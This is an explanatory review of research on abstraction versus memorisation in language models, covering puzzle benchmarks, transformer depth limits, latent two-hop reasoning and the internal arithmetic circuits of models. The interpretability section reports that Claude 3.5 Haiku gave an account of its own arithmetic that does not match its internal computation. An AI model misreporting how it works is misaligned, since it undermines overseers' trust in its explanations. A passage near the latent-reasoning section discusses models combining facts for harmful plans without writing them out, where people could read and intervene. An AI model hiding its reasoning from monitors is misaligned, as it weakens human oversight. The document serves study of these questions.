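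### Knowing the rule and carrying it out

If a model has already learned how to solve Tower of Hanoi, giving it the algorithm shouldn't help much. The lack of improvement therefore fits the view that the models had learned the rule but had trouble carrying it out. When critics raised this point, Shojaee and colleagues responded by repeating the test with Checkers Jumping, which is probably less familiar, and supplying an algorithm didn't help there either. But that algorithm consists of trying every possible move and backing up when stuck. It doesn't identify the right move, so the model still has to do a long search.

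The programming test has the opposite weakness. A program that works for any number of disks expresses the general rule, but Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have recalled the answer. Shojaee and colleagues compare using tools to using software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands the method. A fairer test would ask for a program that solves the puzzle under a new rule, since the model would then have to change the standard solution.

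The River Crossing results are the stronger part of the original case. Claude was almost perfect on the 31 moves of the 5-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it failed on a three-pair River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. If the moves were equally hard, it should have solved nearly all of the shorter puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing is rarer on the web, so the models had less practice. Lawsen replies that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because a Tower of Hanoi player who knows the rule never has to search for the next move. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't tell from this comparison which is right.

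### An independent replication

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position Gemini had reached. It still failed consistently with about 8 disks or more. They conclude that the output limit was only part of the problem and that the model also had trouble reasoning. The limit does not explain these failures well, but accumulating errors could still explain them, because one bad move in any request would spoil the solution.

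When two copies of Gemini took turns and discussed the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, they began to struggle at only 4 disks. They rarely broke the rules but often went in circles, undoing moves they had already made. A slip in a known procedure would usually produce an illegal or misplaced move, so the circling looks less like such a slip. The conversation may have caused the trouble, since Gemini did better at this size without it. A long chain of steps can't be the cause, because a 4-disk puzzle can be solved in 15 moves.

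River Crossing gave very different results. When the puzzles were solvable, Gemini reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take nearly 200 crossings. It also had little trouble when the boat held two, as in the 11-move puzzle that Claude failed. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three.

The 100-pair puzzle is long but simple, since one pair can stay in the boat and ferry each of the others across. With five pairs and a boat for three, very few sequences of crossings work, and no simple pattern produces them. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that difficulty depends more on a puzzle's structure than on its size. The 100-pair result matters more to the dispute about abstraction, because Gemini can hardly have been trained on many examples of that size, so it must have found a pattern and repeated it about a hundred times.

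### Long tasks with nothing to plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt lists common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. They call carrying out these steps *execution*, to distinguish it from planning, which is deciding what steps to take.

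All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first group tested, had less than a 50% chance of keeping the total right for 15 turns. Failure to find the method can't explain this, because the prompt supplied it.

The models' error rate also rose as the task went on, contrary to the simple error model. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier part of the conversation so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. They checked whether the model added the next number correctly to whatever total came before. Adding 12 to a wrong total is no harder than adding it to a right one, yet the models made more mistakes when more of the earlier totals were wrong. Larger models did well in long conversations without errors, but they were just as prone to this effect.

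Language models can become more likely to make a mistake when the preceding text contains their earlier mistakes. Researchers call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a page full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. This departs from following a rule, and critics of language models could fairly cite it. But Qwen3's reasoning models did not show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong, so it isn't a fixed property of transformers.

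Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single answer while being right at least 80% of the time. The last column below applies the simple error model to their results.

| Model | Longest sum | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |
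| DeepSeek-V3, without written steps | 6 at most | 96.3% at most |

The difference between 99.81% and 99.99% would be invisible on most tests, but it makes the longest sum 18 times as long. In general, a model with accuracy *p* per step keeps a success rate of at least *s* for about

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

steps, which grows very quickly as *p* approaches 1. A model can therefore look almost unchanged on short questions and improve greatly on long ones. The reverse also holds, so a model that fails on a long problem may be only slightly worse at each step than one that succeeds.

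Adding numbers, however, doesn't require many sequential steps. A solver can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish 2,176 numbers in 12 rounds. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend tests in which each step depends on the one before. Tower of Hanoi is closer to such a test, provided the solver has to keep track of the position.

### A million moves without an error

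Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves, so a model must average no more than about one error per 1.5 million moves to have even a 50% chance of solving it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports an error-free solution using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode.

They did this by giving each move to a separate call of the model. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle, and the model returned one move and the new position. A standard strategy of this kind requires the player to know only the current position and the previous move. On every other turn, the player moves the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction. On the turns in between, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

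They also had the model vote on every move. Software asked for the same move several times until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and always competes with the same wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

If the model is wrong once in 1,000 moves, it has practically no chance of finishing without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three, as Meyerson and colleagues did, raises it to 99.9%.

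The formula assumes that the model's errors are independent, which was not entirely true. One move, for example, took 18 rounds of voting. The model was wrong about 10% of the time when its answers were very long, so the software discarded any answer over 750 tokens. It also discarded answers in the wrong format. Voting on whole solutions would not have worked, because almost every solution would have contained an error. In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, a majority vote on the final total helped only slightly.

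The error rate per move hardly changed as Meyerson and colleagues added disks, which is the most important result for the question of abstraction. If the model had only a narrow procedure for small puzzles, its error rate should have risen. Twenty disks can be arranged in about 3.5 billion ways, so the model can't have stored the answers. It was applying the strategy in the prompt to positions it had almost certainly never seen.

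But the researchers supplied the strategy, divided up the task and designed the voting. The model did not have to discover the rule, plan ahead or notice its own mistakes. The result shows that a model can apply a stated rule in the same way to puzzles of any size, and that the collapse on long puzzles can come from what happens between steps. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model working alone can find such a rule and stick to it.

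### Deep composition in 2026

Sharma and Chopra, who created EsoLang-Bench, cite a 2026 study by Liu and others that found a similar decline in frontier models. The models had to recognize whether functions built by nesting simpler ones inside each other were *convex*, meaning that their graphs curve upward like a bowl. The models' F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from about 1.0 with 2 levels of nesting to about 0.2 with 100.

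This steep fall involves recent models and a mathematical idea rather than a children's puzzle. But if we treat the F1 score very roughly as a success rate, an error rate of 1.6% per level would be enough to produce it. We can't tell from the two scores whether the models lack a general rule for nested functions or have one but lose track of the levels.

To find out why accuracy falls, researchers have to look at single steps. *LEAD* (2026), a study of Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, has models write down each move and the position it leads to. This separates badly chosen moves from good ones that the model recorded wrongly. In one condition, the model sees only the current position and makes one move, so earlier errors can't affect it. In a similar test for nested functions, researchers could tell the model the correct properties of the inner 99 levels and ask only about the last. A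 model that knew the rule should answer about as well as it does with 2 levels, while one that had learned only the shallow combinations common in textbooks might still fail.

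## What a model can combine without writing out its steps

Some researchers trace failures on multi-step problems to the design of the transformer. If they are right, better training data would not remove these failures. Their evidence comes from mathematical proofs and from questions that a model has to answer by latent reasoning, without writing out its steps.

### A fixed number of layers

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, it updates its representation of every token using the tokens before it. It can do this for all the tokens in a prompt at the same time, but it has to go through the layers in order. A model with 80 layers therefore does 80 updates in sequence before it produces the next token, however hard the question is.

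Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the prompt lists 1,000 swaps of two cups. Following the swaps one by one takes 1,000 rounds. A quicker method is to work out the combined effect of each pair of neighboring swaps, all at the same time, then combine those results in pairs, and so on. This takes about 10 rounds, plus one more each time the list doubles. The model's number of layers is fixed, so unless there is an even quicker method, a long enough list will need more rounds than the layers can carry out.

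Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a general result of this kind in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They showed that for any transformer, a *threshold circuit* of constant depth can do the same computation, however long the input. Threshold circuits consist of simple gates that each check whether at least, or at most, a certain number of their inputs are on. The class of problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve is called TC⁰. Most computer scientists believe that this class excludes many problems, including the five cups, systems of linear equations and general planning.

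The result depends on several conditions:

- The model's size stays fixed while the input grows. The proof doesn't give the length at which a particular model will fail, and the model may solve short problems easily.
- Nobody has proved that TC⁰ excludes these problems. That part rests on widely accepted conjectures.
- The limit mainly concerns perfect accuracy, so a model could still be right much of the time.
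- The model answers without written steps. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a model that reads its own earlier output falls outside their setup.

The first condition matters a lot in the cups example. If each round of the quicker method took two layers, a model with 100 layers could in principle follow 2⁵⁰ swaps, far more than any prompt could hold. The proof therefore does not rule out a model that tracks the cups perfectly in every case anyone will test.

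### Using one fact to look up another

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied a simpler task called *function composition*. The prompt lists the mothers of *n* people and the professions of *n* people, then asks for the profession of John's mother. They proved that a single transformer layer can't always answer correctly if

*n* log₂ *n* > *H*(*d* + 1)*p*

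Here *H* is the number of attention heads (the units that gather information from the rest of the text), *d* is how many numbers each head produces, and *p* is the number of bits in each number.

In the proof, Grace knows the list of mothers, Faye knows the list of professions, and Xavier has to answer the question about John. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that he needs Helen's profession, so her message has to let him look up anyone's. There are *nⁿ* possible lists of professions, and telling them apart takes *n* log₂ *n* bits. If Faye sends fewer, at least two lists produce the same message, and Xavier will sometimes be wrong.

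An attention layer is in Xavier's position because it adds up the contributions from each part of the prompt separately. The list of professions can contribute only *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits to the total. For a layer with *H* = 96 heads, *d* = 128 numbers per head and *p* = 16 bits per number, this is about 198,000 bits, so the limit applies once the lists have more than about 14,000 people. With 30,000 people, the layer would give a wrong answer at least 18% of the time, averaged over all possible lists and questions.

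Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this argument doesn't hold for models with more than one layer. They also remark that Grace's part hardly matters. The same reasoning applies to a long list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", which requires no composition, if the answer has to appear at the last token. The theorem is about how much information one layer can move, and we can't infer from it that large models can't compose facts.

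Their other result, which covers any fixed number of layers, is that a computer could reproduce a transformer's calculation with very little working memory by recomputing intermediate values whenever it needs them. The memory required grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length, roughly enough to keep track of a few positions in the text. If a standard conjecture about memory is true, that is too little memory to determine in general whether a series of allowed steps leads from a starting point to a goal.

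Peng and colleagues believe that this largely explains the failures Dziri and colleagues found. That seems wrong for multiplication. They treat multiplication as a case of evaluating an arbitrary circuit, which is very hard in general, but a special case can be much easier. Threshold circuits of constant depth can multiply whole numbers of any length, so multiplication is within the known limits of a transformer.

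### How written steps lift the limit

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for its next pass through the layers, so a result from the last layer can go back into the first. In the cups problem, the model can write down the ball's position after every swap. Each new position depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so a few layers are enough to compute it, and the model can make as many passes as there are swaps.

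In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much more a model can compute when it writes out a given number of steps. The table gives their results for an input of length *n*, assuming the usual conjectures in complexity theory.

| Number of written steps | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more, with no known problem where the steps help |
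| Proportional to *n* | Follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as the five cups |
| Proportional to *n*² | Determine whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is also a fixed power of *n* |

The proofs of what transformers can compute by writing out steps use a slightly modified transformer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that these proofs typically have the model use its written tokens as a record of a simulated computer's state and memory. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Many long problems would also still require an impractical number of passes through the model.

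*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) points out that telling a model to write intermediate steps helps even though the instruction contains no information about how to solve the problem. We would expect this if part of the benefit comes from the extra passes through the model while it writes those steps.

### Real facts without shortcuts

A *two-hop* question requires two lookups. These need only a fixed number of layers, so none of these limits for deep models rule out answering it without writing out the steps. For example, to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the *bridge* between the two facts.

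A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the bridge. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might answer "United States" just because her name often appears near those words. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such shortcuts. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose starting point and answer never appeared together in any of them. They also excluded questions that a model could answer with the starting point left out, and counted only those for which the model answered correctly when asked for each fact separately.

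They tested 41 models on 7,232 questions. The table shows how often two of the best models answered correctly without writing out the bridge.

| Model | All questions | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The overall scores are low mostly because year questions, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born, make up 96% of the test. Only 166 questions have a country as the bridge. The contrast between the two types is more informative than the overall scores, because it shows that these models can combine facts without writing anything, but that knowing both facts is not always enough. Yang and colleagues speculate that training text more often presents facts about countries together or already combined.

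When GPT-4o wrote out its steps, it answered 92.8% of all the questions correctly, and the type of bridge made much less difference. Larger models were much better than smaller ones when they could write out the steps, but only slightly better when they couldn't.

The models' average score was about three times as high on a similar set of questions where the shortcuts hadn't been removed. In an older test of two-hop questions about celebrities, the starting point and answer appeared together in a single public collection of training text for 85% of the questions. A model could score well on such a test by relying on memorized associations.

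Yang and colleagues checked one small model, OLMo 7B, against its training data. Among 110 two-hop questions for which the model had learned both facts at some point in training, it combined them correctly in 13. In 12 of these, it learned the separate facts first and began to answer the two-hop question later, though the starting point and answer never appeared together in the data it had been trained on. These cases are few, but memorized answers can't easily explain them.

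### Invented facts

Using invented facts rules out shortcuts more completely. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on facts about 693 invented couples. The models learned from separate documents that, for example, Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with answers both with and without written steps. The models had therefore been trained on this task before they were tested on the other 243 couples.

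All four models learned the separate facts and usually combined them correctly when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. The researchers could measure the probability of the right city in two of the models, and it was hardly higher than that of a random city, much as in the reversal-curse experiments.

The model may fail because it stores the facts in the wrong order. If it can look up Hay's birthplace only in layer 10 but doesn't identify Hay as Russ's wife until layer 20, it can't go back to layer 10. But if facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half of the pairs should be in the right order by chance, so order alone can't explain a score near zero. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama to store the marriages in its early layers and the birthplaces in later ones, and it still failed. Training it to represent the spouse internally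 partway through the question didn't help either.

Llama did better when both facts about a couple appeared in the same training document. However, Balesni and colleagues suggest that it may then have learned to link Russ directly to Showing without combining the two facts. Llama also combined facts given in the prompt, where it didn't have to retrieve them from its weights.

The clearest success came from joining an invented fact to a real one. For example, Llama learned that the favorite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala, and was asked who created her favorite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly without written steps. Since it could recall only about 65% of the real facts, this was around a third of the score that perfect composition would have given. But no document could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator, and guessing would have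 scored near zero. This result shows that a language model can join separately learned facts in a single pass, so its failure with two invented facts doesn't reflect a general inability.

### A composing circuit that forms late

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) offer a partial explanation for such uneven results. They trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts about 2,000 invented entities, each linked to others by 20 facts. The training data contained all 40,000 of these simple facts and many two-hop facts, which each combined two simple ones. But 5% of the simple facts were never used in a two-hop fact during training.

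After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned the training data almost perfectly but answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions correctly. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and after about 50 times as many steps, it answered new combinations of the other 95% of facts almost perfectly. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

At first, the model mostly stored each two-hop fact separately. With 7.2 two-hop facts for every simple one, this meant storing about 314,000 facts. A model that combines simple facts needs at most two copies of each, or 80,000 in total. Training favors solutions that store less, partly because it penalizes large weights, so combining facts eventually replaced the stored answers. This happened sooner when the proportion of two-hop facts was higher. With 18 for every simple fact, the model scored 96.7% on new combinations before it had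 finished learning the training data. Adding more data in the same proportions did not make the change happen sooner.

That may be why practice didn't help in the experiment with invented couples, where each spouse was the bridge in only one two-hop fact. Balesni and colleagues mention this possibility, but add that ordinary training text may not have the right proportions either.

The model scored zero on questions that paired facts from the 5% it had never seen combined, even after two million training steps. Wang and colleagues traced this to where the model stored its knowledge. The lower layers looked up the first fact and passed the bridge, the entity the two facts share, to the upper layers, which looked up the second fact. A transformer's layers don't share weights, so the upper layers needed their own copy of any fact used second. They gained copies only of facts that had been used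 second in training, so the model couldn't retrieve the other facts for the second lookup, even though its lower layers stored them.

This also suggests why written steps help so much. Once the model has written the bridge, the next pass starts from the lower layers, which can look up the second fact. This may also explain Llama's success with Scala, since the upper layers could have learned about Scala, but not about Hay, from ordinary training text. The explanation is incomplete, though, because storing the birthplaces in later layers should then have helped, and it didn't.

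Wang and colleagues suggest letting layers share memory or running the same layers repeatedly. Both would change the architecture, so their results give some support to the claim that the architecture causes the limit. But this limit differs from the one in the proofs. Eight layers were enough to answer the questions, but training didn't lead the model to store the remaining facts twice. A model in the same study also learned to compare two entities, and it could do this even with facts it had only seen on their own, because neither lookup depends on the result of the other.

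### Learning to multiply without written steps

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and write only the answer. Ordinary training gave less than 1% accuracy, and a 12-layer model did no better. A two-layer model reached 100% when they trained it on written calculations and removed more of the steps in every round, until only the question and answer remained.

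Two layers are therefore enough for this task, and the failure must come from what ordinary training finds. The model writes the last digit of the answer first. If *aᵢ* and *bⱼ* are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, the running sum for digit *k* of the answer is

*ĉₖ* = (the sum of all *aᵢbⱼ* with *i* + *j* = *k*) + the carry from digit *k* − 1

The digit is the remainder when we divide *ĉₖ* by 10, and the carry is the whole-number quotient. For 23 × 47, the running sums are 21, then 12 + 14 + 2 = 28, then 8 + 2 = 10. From right to left, these give the digits 1, 8 and 0, with a final carry of 1, so the answer is 1081.

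The middle digits are the hardest because they combine the most digit products and depend on earlier carries. With ordinary training, the model quickly learned the first digit and the last two, and later one more, but it never learned the other four. This fits the earlier finding that models' wrong products often begin and end correctly. Training got stuck at a partial solution that small changes to the weights did not improve.

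Bai and colleagues fixed this by adding a training signal that pushed the model to represent the running sum at each digit of the answer, so that the sum could be calculated from its internal activity with a simple linear formula. The model then learned to multiply four-digit numbers without seeing written steps. The signal works only for multiplication, and designing it required already knowing the method. The experiments also used numbers of a single length, so they don't show that the model learned a rule that works for longer ones.

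*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to how the numbers are laid out. If the products form a two-dimensional grid instead of a line of text, each step needs only nearby digits, and a network with 321 parameters can multiply. But that network relies on repeating the same small step, much as a chain of thought relies on repetition. A language model also usually has to work with numbers as they appear in text.

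### Whether needing to write counts against a model

Forbidding a transformer to write out its steps is closer to giving a person a second or two to respond than to taking away their scratch paper in a multiplication test. A person without paper can still take many silent steps one after another, but a transformer that has to answer at once can't.

If a problem needs more sequential steps than a model has layers, the model's need to write out those steps isn't evidence of memorization. The proofs apply to every possible setting of the weights, so even a model with a perfect rule for swapping cups would run out of layers given enough swaps. The proofs don't generally explain why a reasoning model fails after writing thousands of steps, because the bound doesn't apply once a model writes out its steps.

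Models with few layers can handle two-hop questions and four-digit multiplication, so when a model fails at these, the cause is what it learned rather than how many layers it has. A model that correctly combines two facts when it writes out the steps, even facts about people invented for the experiment, has a rule it can apply to new cases, so it has some ability to abstract. But whether it can apply the rule in a single pass seems to depend on how those particular facts appeared in its training. Fodor and Pylyshyn would recognize this as a failure of systematicity, and it remains one even though the model succeeds in writing.

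Having to write out the steps can also limit which connections a model makes. A question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse makes it obvious which step to write first, but many useful connections come without a question. A chemist may notice while reading that a result from another field solves her problem. A model that can combine such facts only in writing would have to mention one of them for some other reason before it could connect them.

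A scale like that of Morris and colleagues grades what a system can do, so the steps a model writes for itself count as part of its performance. A model that needs them would not be rated lower unless the task left no time to write. A test that forbids written steps is better suited to finding out how a model stores what it knows.

Another reason Balesni and colleagues ask what models can do without writing is that, if a model has to write out any complicated plan, people can read it and intervene. They warn against being reassured by two-hop failures, because the facts a model needs for a harmful plan might already be in its prompt, where it can combine them more easily.

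## What models compute when they get the answer right

Some researchers think models combine general rules with stored material, in proportions that vary with the task and even with the question. Wu and colleagues themselves described reasoning and reciting as a continuum. The evidence for this view comes from scores, the activity inside networks and the documents that shaped a model's answers.

### One rule, many frequencies

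In a shift cipher, each letter is replaced by the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". A person who can decode shifts of 1 and 3 can also decode a shift of 2, but GPT-4 usually could not. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that it decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded at least 50% with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with any other shift. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common on the web. Writers use 1 to explain the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and people in online forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

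McCoy and colleagues had predicted this pattern from how developers train language models. They argued that a system trained to predict the next word should do better when the task is common in its training text, when the correct answer is likely text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is likely. They expected these effects even in tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer and probability should be irrelevant. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on pairs of tasks that differ in how often they occur.

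| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Joining letters from a list of words | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Calculating with a given number | Multiply by 9/5, add 32: 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31: 0% |
| Putting English into a play language | Pig Latin: 39% | The same with an invented ending: 13% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |

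The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Reverse alphabetical order may be harder for anyone, but McCoy and colleagues also had GPT-4 sort numbers. Ascending and descending order appear about equally often in web text, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending. It also spelled 99.9% of test words correctly, so poor spelling doesn't explain its failures on the letter tasks.

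The shift ciphers are the cleanest comparison. As with the number bases, size can't explain the scores, because GPT-4 did worse with a shift of 2 than with 1 or 3. It seems to have learned a separate narrow procedure for each common shift instead of one rule that works for any shift. However, frequency doesn't fully explain the scores. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues counted, yet GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. They suggest that its training data may have contained a different mix of documents from the text they counted.

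### Why a likely answer is easier

McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer by swapping unlikely words into ordinary news sentences, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and then shuffling the words to make the sentences even less likely. When the letters were shifted by 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was an unlikely one. The probability of the input mattered less. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of likely sentences and 11% of unlikely ones.

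Bayes' rule shows why the answer's probability can matter:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The first term on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded letters, and the second measures how likely it is as English. Suppose the letters fit "dogs" 20 times as well as "they", but "they" is 100 times as likely to come after "Are". The wrong word is then five times as probable as the right one. If the model decoded perfectly, the letters would rule out "they", and its likelihood as English would make no difference. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behavior should resemble this calculation whenever the decoding leaves some doubt, not that the model carries it out.

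This effect suggests that the model applies the rule unreliably and fills the gaps with plausible text. People do much the same when they read bad handwriting, so the effect doesn't show that the model lacks the rule. Some of GPT-4's errors fit this explanation. Others, especially with rare shifts, have little to do with the coded message. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

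McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for a model than others, not that any task is impossible. They mostly used simple prompts and expected step-by-step reasoning to raise the scores.

### The same tests on a reasoning model

McCoy, Yao and colleagues found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) that OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on the rare tasks. It correctly formed acronyms from second letters 99.9% of the time, and its scores on the common and rare versions of the original tasks were similar. But its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

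A model can score nearly perfectly on two tasks even if one is harder for it, so McCoy and colleagues made some of the tasks harder. When every word in the list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It was also better at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 12 when the sentences were less likely.

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but disclosed its length. The model used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although it got almost all of both right. This is consistent with the model having a quick method for the familiar task and having to work through the unfamiliar one. Similar accuracy on two tasks therefore doesn't show that a model is equally skilled at both. But the longer method did work, and a model that could only recite would not have had such a method.

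Nobody appears to have repeated all of these tests on 2026 models, but newer studies of counting show a similar change of method. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) asked seven models which of two letters appeared more often in a sequence. A correct count gives every position equal weight. When the models answered immediately, they used a crude shortcut in which the last few letters had far more influence than the rest, and on average they scored barely above chance or below it. When the same models reasoned first, they weighted the positions nearly equally, which is close to the correct rule.

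Simple counting tasks may soon be too easy to reveal such differences. On the letter-counting test in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models averaged 80.3% accuracy without reasoning and 99.3% with it, but the two Claude models were right every time with or without reasoning.

### How one model adds 36 and 59

Scores give only indirect evidence of how a model reaches its answers. Researchers can also record which parts of a network are active during a calculation, then change that activity to see whether the answer changes. They often describe the activity using *features*, which are patterns that respond to a recognizable property, such as a number ending in 6.

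Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once:

1. One path handles approximate size. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for a sum of about 92.
2. The other path handles only the last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for "ends in 5".
3. The two results combine. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

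No step in this computation carries the 1. Carrying is unnecessary because the approximate path only has to be accurate enough to choose between 85, 95 and 105. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, writing that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

The second path depends on memorization, since the model has in effect stored the table of one-digit sums, as most people have. But the model also uses this table outside arithmetic exercises. The feature for 6 plus 9 is active when the model completes a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 is from 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changes the predicted year to 1998. The stored sum is therefore part of a procedure that works across settings.

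This account covers a few prompts in one model, and such maps capture only part of what a network does. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports a similar division in the models it examined, where some parts mainly estimate the size of the answer and others mainly compute properties such as whether it is odd or even.

### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) examines individual neurons in four models, including two versions of Llama 3. In one example, 226 − 68 = 158, a neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. If a second neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raised those of numbers from 140 to 165, no single neuron would identify the answer, but 158 would be the only number whose score all three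 raised.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". In the smaller Llama model, they matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple patterns like these. They then switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy, initially about 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the pattern and by less on other problems. This is hard to reconcile with a stored table, where damage should affect individual sums, or with a single algorithm, where it should affect all sums.

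Problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than those it got right, but together these neurons gave the correct answer less support, so the mistakes were not due to missing heuristics. In Pythia, a model whose developers published snapshots from its training, the heuristics built up gradually and were already the main method at the earliest stage when the model could add well.

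Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor simple memorization. But the researchers chose the categories of heuristic themselves, and rules that seem disorderly to people may have an order they missed. The models also read a number such as 226 as a single token, so they couldn't easily work digit by digit as people do. Models that read each digit separately might use a different method.

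A transformer can learn a more orderly method for arithmetic than a bag of heuristics. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer only on six-digit addition and worked out the algorithm it had learned. They copied its weights into a larger model, which reused the addition circuits for subtraction.

### Adding months in base 10

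Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found more orderly computation, and more reuse of it, in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked, for example, which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts 14 to February. Earlier work had shown that it represents the months in a circle, so it could have moved six places around the circle instead.

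The evidence comes from moving a model's internal activity from one prompt to another. When Feucht and colleagues moved the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved it from a question about August into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. In one layer, 28 neurons perform much of the computation for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%.

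These neurons fall into groups, each tracking the sum on a dial with a different number of positions. For 18 + 4, a dial with 2 positions shows the answer is even, and one with 10 positions shows it ends in 2. A dial with 20 positions narrows the options below 100 to 2, 22, 42, 62 and 82, and one with 50 positions then leaves only 22. Individually, these neurons might look like the unrelated heuristics of Nikankin and colleagues, but together they form something closer to a method. However, Feucht and colleagues studied only one layer in detail and may have missed some neurons for the larger dials.

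This adder works on months and hours as well as numbers, so the model has abstracted addition from the things it adds. But its dials fit base 10, even for weekdays and months, where 7 and 12 would be more natural. The conversion at the end is even less general. The model can turn 14 into February, but it can't do explicit arithmetic modulo 12, which requires the same step without the months.
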